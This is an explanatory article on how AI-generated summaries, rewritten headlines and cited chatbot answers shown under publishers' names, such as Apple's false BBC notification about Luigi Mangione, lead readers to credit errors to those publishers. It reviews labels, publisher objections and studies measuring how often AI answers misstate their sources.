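# How displaying AI-generated text under a trusted name leads readers to credit its errors to that source

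## How generated text comes to appear under a trusted name

Many AI products write short texts about published material and show them beside the publisher's name, logo or web link. A phone condenses a newspaper's alerts into one line. A chatbot answers a question and puts a link to a website after each sentence. In both cases the words were written by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and the publisher usually never saw them. When the words are wrong, readers may credit the error to the publisher.

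An *attribution display* is any part of a screen that shows or implies who a piece of text comes from, such as a logo, byline, app icon, citation or link. The *named source* is the publisher, expert or other person whose name appears with the generated text.

### The Apple and BBC case

In December 2024 Apple brought Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to newer iPhones, iPads and Macs in the UK. One feature groups notifications from the same app and puts a one-line summary at the top of the stack, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. Within days some iPhone users saw a summary under the name BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. He was under arrest in the United States over the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of a healthcare insurer. BBC News' *BBC complains to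 Apple over misleading shooting headline* quotes the summary in full. Its other two items were about a Syrian mother who hoped Bashar al-Assad would be punished and a police raid on the office of South Korea's president. Both were accurate, so a reader who checked the summary against other news that day would have found two of its three items confirmed.

The BBC wrote three headlines, each much longer than its share of the summary, and sent them as separate alerts. Apple's model replaced them with a single line, which the phone showed under the BBC app's name and icon, as it does with any notification from that app. The technology writer Snell pointed out in *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That’s not enough* that the model condensed headlines, which human editors had already condensed from the articles. Any qualifications the editors had left out were therefore missing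 from the model's input, and the model could drop more.

No editor checked the summaries before readers saw them. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Willison (2024) understood that the phone itself generated them, using an Apple model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; 3 billion is small for a language model). The wording also depended on which alerts were waiting on a given phone. Most people's summaries were therefore probably unique, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Unlike a newspaper that prints an error, the BBC had no master copy to correct, and it could learn of a false summary only if someone sent in a screenshot.

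The only sign that the text was not the BBC's was an icon of an arrow and two lines of text, and heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* found it surprising that Apple offered nothing more. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought the icon clever but its meaning far from obvious. Most users did not know to look for it, including people who had turned on Apple Intelligence knowing it was unfinished, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025). Gruber concluded that a user could reasonably presume the BBC had reported the shooting. This is an experienced observer's judgement and not a measurement, but it is easy to accept because readers already knew the BBC's name and would have had to learn what the arrow meant. Many had also not chosen the summaries specifically, because switching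 on Apple Intelligence turned them on by default, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*.

Other errors came before and after. On 21 November 2024 a summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A ProPublica journalist posted the screenshot, which BBC News could not independently verify. In early January 2025, according to a summary of BBC alerts, Luke Littler had won the PDC World Championship in darts. The BBC's story was about the semi-final, and Littler did not play the final until hours later. On the same day some users of the BBC Sport app read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the underlying story appears to have been about João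 Lucas Reis da Silva, an openly gay Brazilian player.

All of these false lines were close to a true story. The model turned a warrant into an arrest, a semi-final into a title, and a little-known player into the most famous name in the sport. The lines read like something the BBC or the New York Times might have published because the model based them on stories those organisations did publish. A reader who judged a line by whether it sounded like the outlet would have found little sign that it was false.

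### What Apple changed

Apple first responded, in January 2025, by promising an update that would "further clarify" which text was a summary. Within about two weeks it suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Other apps kept their summaries, now shown in italics. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reported that Apple also added a lock screen control for choosing whether to summarise a given app, and a notice, shown when a user first turned the feature on, that it was a beta and might produce unexpected results.

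News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, in July 2025 and reached all users that autumn. This time they carried the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* described as permanent and specific to news apps. A one-time prompt for each app also let users choose whether to keep receiving summaries. During set-up, only the news category carried a red warning, which AppleInsider quoted as "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information".

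The written line is an *AI label*, a visible notice that an AI system wrote or summarised a text. AI labels are a type of *provenance label*, which is any notice or record of where a text came from, including signed records attached to a file. Italics are a weak label, as the arrow was, because they inform only readers who already know what Apple means by them. Readers can understand the written line without that knowledge, but it names Apple's product, and they must still work out that the BBC did not choose the words. The red warning is more explicit, but users see it at set-up, perhaps months before the alert it might have helped them with.

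9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no reports of new controversies a month after the public release. Its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all apps but could now recall none. That is encouraging, but Apple appears to have improved the model at the same time as it added the label, so the absence of complaints cannot show which change was responsible, or how readers interpreted the errors that remained. Apple still offers the feature, and its guide to the 2026 software for its Vision Pro headset explains how users choose which notifications to summarise. Senders, including publishers, could not opt out as of July 2026, according to Lane (2026) in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, an article for Courier, which sells notification software.

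### Displays that imply less

A publisher's own notification implies authorship more strongly than almost any other attribution display. Readers who install the BBC's app expect anything that arrives under its icon to come from the BBC. Other products link generated text to trusted names more loosely.

Rewritten headlines in Google Discover, a feed of personalised stories in Google's smartphone app, closely resemble the notification. In late 2025 Google began testing headlines there that a model had written to replace the publishers' own, and in January 2026 it made them a regular feature. According to 9to5Google, Google justified this by saying that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". The Verge complained in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* that publications' names appeared right next to the new headlines, so readers could think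 the publications had written them. Google included a notice, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but readers had to tap "See more" to find it.

In a separate experiment in March 2026, Google used a language model to rewrite headlines in its main search results. The company told the Columbia Journalism Review that the experiment was small, that it did not plan to roll the feature out, and that automated systems had produced titles and snippets in Search for many years. The examples below come from the Review's article, *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, as well as 9to5Google and The Decoder, a news site about AI.

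| Story | What the publisher's version conveyed | Headline Google showed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica on Valve's Steam Machine | It looks like a console, but buyers should not expect a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" | The Decoder |
| 9to5Google on wireless charging | The faster Qi2 charger is rarely worth buying for its speed | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | 9to5Google |
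| PCMag on foreign drones | The opposite of a reversal of the US ban | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | Columbia Journalism Review |
| A report on graphics card sales | One AMD card outsold a whole Nvidia series at one German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | The Decoder |
| The Verge on Copilot (in Search) | "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" | "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again" | Columbia Journalism Review |

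The first three headlines are false. Each word of the graphics card headline can be defended, but the headline gives readers a much larger claim than the one in the report. The Copilot headline mainly changes the tone, which a newsroom might mind as much as an error because tone also affects what readers think of the publication.

Google defends the Discover headlines by saying they only serve as titles for trending topics. The distinction between a topic title and an article headline may be real inside Google's system, where one topic can cover several articles, but it is hard to see on the screen. According to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026), the aggregated topics look much like ordinary news stories, so readers may blame publishers for misleading titles. Readers can notice the mismatch only if they tap through to the article and see its original headline.

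A generated summary can also appear under several publishers' names at once. In June 2026 Google was showing some Discover users about two sentences of AI text, followed by the logos of the outlets that the text drew on. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an example found by Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the British newspaper group Reach. It grouped 14 publishers that had covered Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert. The row of logos suggests that all 14 reported what the summary says, even though readers are unlikely to think that they wrote it together. The outlets had taken several different angles on the event. Agius could open the link to only one of them, People magazine, and so could not have checked the summary against the other 13 without finding their articles separately.

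### How an assistant produces a cited answer

An answer with citations is the format that least implies that the named source wrote the text. The reader has asked an assistant a question and can see that the words are the assistant's. The link after a sentence indicates that the cited page supports it, which can be wrong because of how the link is added.

Suppose someone had asked an AI assistant, on the afternoon of the darts final, how Luke Littler was getting on. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries and runs them. Software fetches the resulting pages, cuts them into passages and keeps those closest to the question in wording or meaning. One of these might come from the BBC's report on the semi-final. The software numbers the passages and gives them to the language model, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes the answer a word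 or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. It generates the passage numbers it cites in the same way. If it cites the BBC passage, the interface turns that number into a link that shows the BBC's name or icon.

In some products, the model writes the answer first, and a second program then looks for pages that resemble each sentence and adds links to those pages.

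Neither routine on its own ensures that the page supports the sentence. The model may shorten "won the semi-final of the world championship" to "won the world championship", as Apple's summary did. It may add a detail from its training that none of the retrieved pages contains. It may also merge two reports and cite only one, or write a true sentence and put the wrong citation number after it. Developers can add a step that compares each sentence with the passage it cites. This catches some errors, but another model usually does the comparison, and it can also be wrong. An *unsupported claim* is a statement in an AI answer that its cited source does not support. The link beside an unsupported claim may work and lead to a genuine BBC page, so readers can find the fault only by opening the page and looking for the statement.

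A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote a sentence may still believe it because it links to the BBC, and may believe it more firmly than a notification on a lock screen. The ordering here, from notification to citation, is therefore not a ranking of harm.

### Belief, blame and memory

The reader of the Mangione alert could have gone wrong in three separate ways, each at a different time.

The first, *credibility transfer*, is a rise in belief in a text at the moment of reading, caused by the name shown with it. To measure it, a researcher has to show the same false line to some people with the BBC's name and to others with no name or an unfamiliar one, then compare what share of each group believes it. If the shares are equal, the name had no effect on belief, however many people the line misled.

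Readers can assign blame only after they learn that Mangione did not shoot himself. They may then think less of the BBC, Apple, both or neither. A publisher has reason to care about blame even where credibility transfer is small, because a reader who never believed the claim can still conclude that the BBC has become careless.

*Misattribution* means crediting a statement to a source that did not make it. Readers can do this immediately, by taking the summary for the BBC's own words. They can also do it weeks later, even if they understood at the time that Apple's software wrote the summary, if they remember the claim and the BBC's name but forget the software's role. They then have the same false memory as readers who mistook the source from the start.

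Belief in the alert, blame for its error and later memory of its source need not change together. Someone who believes the alert and never hears of the correction will not blame anyone. Someone who hears of the correction at once and blames Apple may still tell a friend a month later that the BBC once reported Mangione's suicide attempt. A safeguard therefore has to be judged on each outcome separately. Apple's written line could in principle shift the blame from the BBC to Apple without reducing belief in the alert, and readers could then forget the line before they forget the BBC's name.

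## Four views on names and labels

After the Mangione alert, the BBC objected to its name appearing above words it had not written, while Apple promised to make it clearer that its software had written them. Others doubt that clearer labels would help much. Psychologists who study memory have found that people soon forget labels, and some researchers who design chatbots would rather make the answers correct and give readers evidence they can check.

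### No name without the owner's approval

In December 2024 a BBC spokesperson said audiences had to be able to trust anything "published in our name and that includes notifications", according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024). The BBC treats a lock screen as a place where it publishes, like its website, and expects to decide what appears there under its name. Its reputation depends on editors who check reports before publication and correct them afterwards. Apple's summaries benefited from that reputation without either safeguard. After further errors, the BBC complained that some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported*.

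Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, asked Apple to remove the feature. Its technology head, Vincent Berthier, argued that false information attributed to a news outlet damages the outlet's credibility and endangers the public's right to reliable news. Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024) gives two reasons for RSF's demand. The first is that generative AI is "still too immature" to inform the public, in which case the feature could return with a better model. The second is that language models work by probability, which RSF thought "automatically disqualifies" them for this purpose, however low their error rate. 9to5Mac's *Call to ban Apple Intelligence summary feature after Luigi Mangione error* found RSF's statement vague enough to cover anything from Apple's summaries to all generative AI.

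The argument from immaturity is the stronger of the two. Human editors also make mistakes, and RSF itself had worked on Spinoza, a language model developed by and for the media. RSF has most consistently asked for regulation. Six months before the alert, RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* (2024) recommended that the EU class AI systems that distribute news as high-risk, a category that carries stricter duties under the EU's AI Act. Berthier said after the alert that the Act had left a legal gap by not classing them this way.

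Britain's National Union of Journalists also wanted the feature removed. Prolific North's *NUJ backs BBC over Apple Intelligence ‘fake news’ summaries* reports that the union's general secretary, Laura Davison, said the public should not have to second-guess the accuracy of the news they receive. Her objection applies to labels as well as errors, because a label works by making readers second-guess what they read.

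Publishers have since made a broader demand, that AI developers use news content only with the originator's authorisation. This is the first of five principles for AI developers that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters in 56 countries, and the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) proposed in May 2025, according to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025). FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* explains that a later campaign shortened this to "No consent – no content". Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, wanted publishers to control "whether and how their content is used".

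Publishers still want their names to appear in AI products. Another of the five principles is that readers should be able to see and reach the original news source. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the EBU and BBC asked for attribution "in an agreed format with prominent links to original content". They want their names to show where the facts came from, but object when a name makes it look as if they approved wording they never saw.

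A publisher can let an AI company use its articles without approving each sentence that a model writes from them. The BBC could sign a licence, receive a fee and a prominent link, and still find its logo next to a false statement. To approve every sentence, someone would have to read it before it was shown. This is feasible for a rewritten headline that Google shows to many people, and Willison thought it irresponsible to let a model summarise headlines without human review. But each phone generates its own Apple summaries, so reviewing them all first isn't feasible. Applied strictly, this position therefore leaves Apple little choice but to show publishers' alerts as written.

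Publishers also have commercial reasons for wanting control. In their principles, they ask for fair recognition of the value of news, and the EBU and BBC cite the Financial Times, which reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search. Paying publishers would not have prevented the Mangione alert, so whether to pay them is a separate question from how their names are used.

The argument about names is strongest when the misattributed statement might be true. Google's assistant Gemini, answering a question about the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, named the Swedish public broadcaster SVT among critics who argue that his reforms undermined democratic institutions. SVT had not made that criticism, and its reviewer called the answer "deeply troubling", according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Believing the criticism would not harm readers who already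 agree with it, but the false attribution would still damage SVT's claim to be impartial.

Some broadcasters also fear a wider loss of trust. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, warned in its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". Nieman Lab reported that Deborah Turness, then in charge of BBC News, worried that AI distortion would undermine people's "already fragile faith in facts". Experiments and surveys can test these predictions about readers, but not the principle that an organisation should control its own name.

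### A clear label lets readers judge

In its January 2025 reply, Apple promised a clearer label and said that its AI features were still in beta and that it was improving them with users' feedback. It encouraged people to report any "unexpected" summary and, as heise online reported, told the BBC that receiving summaries was optional. In effect, Apple argued that readers can choose the feature, see which words come from software and help to correct it. The argument about choice is weak because Apple had turned the summaries on by default.

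The BBC welcomed the suspension that followed, according to The Star's *Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications* (2025). Apple later brought back news summaries with a label but did not adopt the BBC's principle.

Advertising law offers a fuller defence of labels, which Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020) set out in *Source memory for advertisements*, although their own results made them doubt it. Readers have a right to consider the source of a message when they judge it. An advertisement that looks like a news article takes that right away, because readers cannot allow for the advertiser's interest if they don't know it wrote the text. Many countries therefore require a notice such as "Advertisement" close to the text. By the same reasoning, a reader who knows that software condensed the BBC's headlines can give the result the same trust they give software.

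With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance whether each summary is true, and Apple does not need to negotiate with every publisher whose alerts reach a phone. People who like the summaries can also keep them. 9to5Mac's reviewer had found them among the most useful AI features even in iOS 18, despite their errors.

Apple asks more of publishers in its own news app, Apple News. Articles that AI generated or helped to generate should carry a byline or co-byline that says so, and publishers must also mark them in the file's metadata. Publishers need not mention AI if a journalist composed the article and checked all the information in it. Apple gives reader trust as a reason for its rules. Readers learn who wrote an article from its byline, and in a notification they look to the app's icon instead. If Apple applied its byline rule to notifications, its own name would appear beside the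 BBC's or replace it.

Even a prominent label helps only readers who understand what it means. Tech.co's *Apple Promises to ‘Improve’ AI News Labelling After Complaints* suggested that a label might encourage caution if users understood that AI can be inaccurate. heise online was less hopeful, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already tell users in small print to check the output and that very few users do. A critic quoted in Futurism's *Poisoned Apple* complained that Apple's label "just transfers the responsibility to users".

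Supporters of disclosure could answer that its purpose is to give readers some responsibility. That works fairly well for advertisements, because readers know which way an advertiser is likely to distort the facts. An AI label is less helpful, because readers learn from it that a summary could be wrong but not which part or in what way.

Labels may also lose their effect if readers see too many of them. In June 2026 the EBU and several groups of private broadcasters wrote to the European Commission about draft guidelines on labelling under the AI Act. They feared that a broad definition of "deepfake" would force them to label large amounts of harmless material. In the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), its lawyer Sophia Wistehube argued that if warnings are everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". This is a prediction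 rather than a finding, and broadcasters have an interest in lighter rules for their own programmes. Still, it would apply equally to a footer under every summary on a phone.

### Readers forget labels

Bell and colleagues accept that a label can help people while they are reading, but have doubts about whether it helps afterwards. A label can help later only if the reader noticed it, stored it in memory together with the statement, and can retrieve it. *Source memory*, the recall of where a statement came from, is often much poorer than memory for the statement itself. When source memory fails, people rely on *source guessing*, inferring the source from how well the statement fits what they know of the possible sources.

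In the experiments by Bell and colleagues, labels initially influenced how credible people found product claims, but people soon forgot most of the labels. The researchers concluded that compulsory advertising labels are "only effective in the short term". They called for other ways to deal with advertisements that imitate trustworthy sources in appearance, language and content, but did not propose a specific one.

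Guessing the source could be especially unhelpful with AI summaries of news. A person who has forgotten the label on an outlandish product claim may still guess correctly that it came from an advertisement. But the Mangione line sounded like BBC news, so someone who had forgotten Apple's part in it would probably guess the BBC.

The conclusion from advertising may not carry over to AI summaries, for two reasons. First, participants saw dozens of unfamiliar product claims in a row, whereas an iPhone owner sees the same Apple label every day and might learn the general rule that Apple writes the summaries. The owner could apply that rule later without remembering the label on any particular summary. Second, people make many decisions immediately, such as whether to open a story or forward it to a friend, and a label that works for half a minute may be enough for those.

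Forgetting could affect belief as well as attribution. Psychologists use the term *sleeper effect* when a message that people at first discounted, for instance because they distrusted its source, becomes more persuasive over time. One explanation is that people remember the message but no longer connect it with their reason for doubting it. If AI labels work in the same way, a reader who at first distrusted a labeled summary might find it more convincing a few weeks later.

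### Accuracy and evidence matter more

Some research suggests that learning whether an answer is right affects readers' judgment more than the signals displayed with it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested displays of a chatbot's confidence and sources in *When Should I Trust This?* The displays had a small effect on how people judged an answer, and that effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A company that wants lasting trust should therefore focus more on the accuracy of its answers than on the design of its labels.

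Readers of a false news alert, however, often never learn that it was false, so even a small effect of the display on their first impression may persist. Warren and colleagues, who do not recommend dropping such displays, want designers to help people interpret a model's confidence and to build information about sources into the interface. In their interviews, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source.

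Better citations are the other half of this approach. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) address two problems with ordinary citation links: readers have little idea of what they will find behind a link, and reading the source takes effort. In their design, clicking on a sentence splits it into separate claims. Choosing a claim shows how many passages support or contradict it, followed by the passages themselves. The reader can then open the original document at the right place, next to a short explanation of how the passage bears on the claim. If the passage relies on another study, the reader can often unfold an excerpt from that study too.

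Each step takes little effort, so readers can stop as soon as they have seen enough. The design suits someone who wants to examine a claim, and Kambhamettu and colleagues tried it with 15 graduate and medical students reading about research. A lock screen has no room for anything like it, and a person glancing at an alert has not asked to see evidence.

The EBU and BBC partly share this view. Their first demand, ahead of control for publishers, is that AI developers rapidly reduce errors and regularly publish their results for each language and market. In their toolkit, they argue that users must be able to check an assistant's claims because no editor directly oversees its answers. The cited page must contain the specific information, and readers must be able to open and understand it. Microsoft's Copilot failed this test when it cited a German-language documentary to support an English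 answer.

An accurate summary avoids most of these problems. Readers who believe it are not misled, there is no error to blame on the publisher, and it matters less if readers later forget who wrote the words. The SVT case is an exception only if "accurate" refers just to the facts about Orbán. An assistant that also had to be accurate about who said what would have left SVT out.

### Where the views fit together

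One product can combine most of these remedies. The EBU and BBC want control for publishers, fewer errors, better links, and more effort from AI developers to tell users that errors are likely. In their toolkit, they also call for assistants to separate statements in their own voice from those that come from a named source. This would be a kind of AI label for individual sentences, and it would protect publishers' names as well as inform readers. Apple warns users during set-up to verify information, which they can do only if the original is easy to reach. Bell and colleagues do not object to labels shown at the moment of reading.

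These views conflict when someone offers one remedy in place of another. Apple restored news summaries with a label, although RSF and the journalists' union had wanted them removed. RSF's argument from probability is also at odds with the hope that better models will solve the problem, which the EBU and BBC partly share.

Even if everyone accepted the same evidence, they would still disagree about whether an organisation is entitled to control how its name is used. The BBC could claim this right even if no reader had ever believed a false summary or blamed the BBC for one, so measuring readers' beliefs cannot settle the question. The rest of the dispute depends largely on six questions of fact.

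| Question | A "yes" favours | A "no" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI products often misstate the sources they name? | Removing the feature, or having people review the text | Keeping it with a label |
| Does a trusted name make readers more likely to believe false text? | Taking the name off text its owner has not approved | Treating the problem mainly as one of reputation |
| Do readers blame the named source for the error? | More control for publishers | Leaving AI companies to answer for their own mistakes |
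| Do AI labels make readers less likely to believe false text? | Clear labels | Accuracy and human review |
| Does the effect of a label last? | Relying on a label at the moment of reading | Measures that do not depend on memory |
| Do readers check the sources? | Better citations | Preventing errors before readers see them |

The answers may differ between products. The EBU and BBC reported that journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the assistants' responses they reviewed in 2025, but that figure covers chatbots, not notification summaries.

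Even if labels make readers less likely to believe false summaries, they may lower belief in true ones by the same amount. Readers would then be more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. Fewer people would believe errors shown under the BBC's name, but fewer would also believe its accurate reporting.

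## How often AI answers misstate the sources they name

The case for removing a publisher's name from AI-generated text depends partly on how often the text misstates what the publisher reported. Published error rates range from 11% to 56%. Both of those figures are for AI Overviews, which Google shows above its search results, but the 11% is a share of individual claims and the 56% is a share of whole answers. Interpreting any of the rates requires knowing what the researchers counted as an error.

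### Wrong facts, wrong sources and unsupporting links

An AI answer can be false even when the article it cites is correct. When the BBC tested Microsoft's Copilot with a question about the rape survivor Gisèle Pelicot, Copilot answered that blackouts and memory loss had led her to uncover the crimes against her. She actually learned of them when police showed her videos from her husband's devices, as reported in the BBC article that Copilot cited. A reader who trusts the citation will attribute the error to the BBC.

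An answer can also name the wrong source. Perplexity, an AI search assistant, said the Covid-19 inquiry's report had called the early response to the pandemic in Wales "passive, slow and disjointed". The criticism may be fair, but it came from a lawyer for bereaved families, not the inquiry. Fortune (2025) described a milder version of this error from a Columbia study, in which AI search tools cited copied or syndicated versions of news articles. The text at such a link may be accurate, but the credit goes to a site that only republished it.

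AI answers can also state a correct fact but cite a source that does not support it. Asked about shoplifting, Copilot described "days of action" with plain-clothes officers and cited a BBC article that mentions neither. Some of the details appear to come from a police website, which Copilot did not cite. The answer therefore credited the BBC with reporting it had not done, and readers could blame the BBC if the police later corrected their account.

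Readers can fairly hold a named source responsible only for what its page contains. The BBC would deserve blame for the Pelicot error if its article had included it. It deserves neither credit nor blame for the plain-clothes officers. Responsibility is harder to assign when the page is old. When asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC live page from 2022 and wrote that Nicola Sturgeon, who had since left office, had "recently" launched a fresh campaign. The page was accurate when the BBC's journalists wrote it, but Copilot chose it and added the word "recently", so this error is Copilot's too.

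### The broadcasters' tests

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics rated each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context. They found a significant issue of some kind in 51% of answers and at least a minor one in 91%. The BBC published the results in February 2025.

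Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors, such as a wrong date or number. The BBC also reported that 13% of the quotes taken from its articles were altered or missing from the article cited. It calculated that figure by dividing eight faulty quotes by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotes, so it is a rough guide at best. In one of the eight, Perplexity replaced "funny" with "loving" in a tribute from the singer Liam Payne's family.

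Some of the faults did not involve false statements. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the BBC when they described proposed limits on assisted dying as "strict". The word came from Kim Leadbeater, the MP who introduced the bill, and the answers left out the opponents the BBC had also quoted. Many readers would not call this an error, but it is a serious one for a broadcaster that has to be impartial.

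The EBU and the BBC then ran a larger test in mid-2025 and published it that October. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, and some added questions about their own countries. The journalists found that 45% of answers had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details.

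Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, some of which had other problems too. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a trade body's reprint of the EBU's announcement, describes these sourcing problems as "missing, misleading, or incorrect attributions". The 31% is not a rate of misattribution, because it includes answers with no sources, which cannot credit a claim to the wrong one. In the BBC's first test, 26% of Gemini's answers gave no sources.

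Gemini also raises the overall figure. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing. Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, reports rates of 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, an average of about 34%.

Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about half a year. This is a better guide to progress than the overall fall from 51% to 45%, because the two tests used different mixes of broadcasters. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had probably not repeated the test by then.

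### Summaries in AI browsers

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (July 2026) reported more favourable results in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They tested the assistants built into three browsers: Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, their software opened political news articles from 15 US outlets and asked each browser for a summary, producing 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

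GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, then split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. It counted a sentence as supported only if the article backed every fact in it. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. The researchers checked 880 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 94%.

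The table shows the average share of supported sentences for eight of the outlets, including the highest and lowest.

| Outlet | All three browsers | Chrome | Comet | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 87.0% | 83.5% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| MSNBC | 85.8% | 81.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| The New York Times | 83.8% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Reuters | 83.4% | 77.9% | 83.4% | 88.9% |
| Associated Press | 81.8% | 74.7% | 83.1% | 87.5% |
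| CBS News | 80.8% | 71.4% | 82.6% | 88.5% |
| The Guardian | 79.6% | 71.4% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Fox News | 79.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| *All 15 outlets* | 82.8% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 88.3% |

Scores depended more on the browser than on the outlet. Edge's summaries of the same CBS News articles scored 17 points higher than Chrome's. An outlet's political leaning made no significant difference. A publisher's risk therefore depends heavily on which browser its readers choose.

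Some of the unsupported sentences were accurate. A researcher examined the 163 sentences in the sample of 880 that the article contradicted or did not confirm. In 38, the browser had added accurate background or used something elsewhere on the page, such as a video title. In one more, it had corrected the article, which gave a chapter title from Anthony Fauci's memoir as the title of the book. Only nine sentences contained pure invention, but each was in a different summary, so a reader would meet an invented claim in about one in ten of the 90 summaries.

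Summarising an open article is also an easier task than the one the broadcasters set. The browser already has the right page, whereas an assistant answering a question must first find pages and decide which to trust. Many of the faults in the BBC's test, including the Sturgeon answer, began with that choice. Xia and colleagues think their results justify less pessimism than the earlier tests did. That is true for summaries of a single article, but the results are weak evidence about answers to open questions.

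The researchers also excluded about 630 Chrome responses that looked like valid summaries although a security check had blocked the page. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know how well browsers summarise articles they can read, but the Chrome figure therefore leaves out cases where the browser may have written a summary without having the article.

### When two speakers become one

Attribution errors were the largest group of faults, at 51 of the 163 sentences. Xia and colleagues found that they often arise when a summary combines statements from different people, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" become "A and B said X and Y".

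Suppose the BBC reports on a hospital closure, quoting the mayor as saying the closure will eliminate 200 jobs and a nurses' leader as saying managers hid a safety report. A model shortens this to: "The mayor and the nurses' leader said the closure will eliminate 200 jobs and that managers hid a safety report."

This sentence credits two people with the same two statements, and two of those four attributions are false. Crediting the nurses' leader with the job figure does little harm. But the mayor appears to have accused hospital managers of a cover-up, and a BBC link beside the sentence suggests that the BBC reported the accusation. The mistake is hard to spot because both people and both statements are in the article. A reader who skims it for "mayor" and "safety report" will find them, and has to check who said what to catch the error.

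In a milder case from the study, a summary misattributed details about immigration raids in Chicago. One rights advocate had told reporters to expect around 200 agents and sweeps before dawn, while local officials had spoken only of raids in several cities. The summary attributed all of this to "rights advocates and local officials", which made one advocate's details sound like official information.

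### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews combine several pages into one answer, so their accuracy depends on choosing sources as well as summarising them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 to split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the pages its Overview cited. Two people checked 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 98.

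The cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims: 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed with each other, and 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, one Overview described NASA's Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate may be lower. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check, so some accurate forecasts counted as errors.

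However, the 11% may understate how often an Overview misstates a particular publisher, because Grok compared each claim with all the pages the Overview cited, usually about eight. A claim with a BBC link beside it would pass even if only a Reuters page further down supported it. The study therefore misses cases where the wrong publisher gets the credit.

Xu and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited websites. The sites that Overviews cited were more credible, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page. But a site's credibility had almost no relation to whether it supported the claim (a correlation of about 0.05). Readers can therefore infer very little from a respected name next to a claim about whether that publisher's page supports it.

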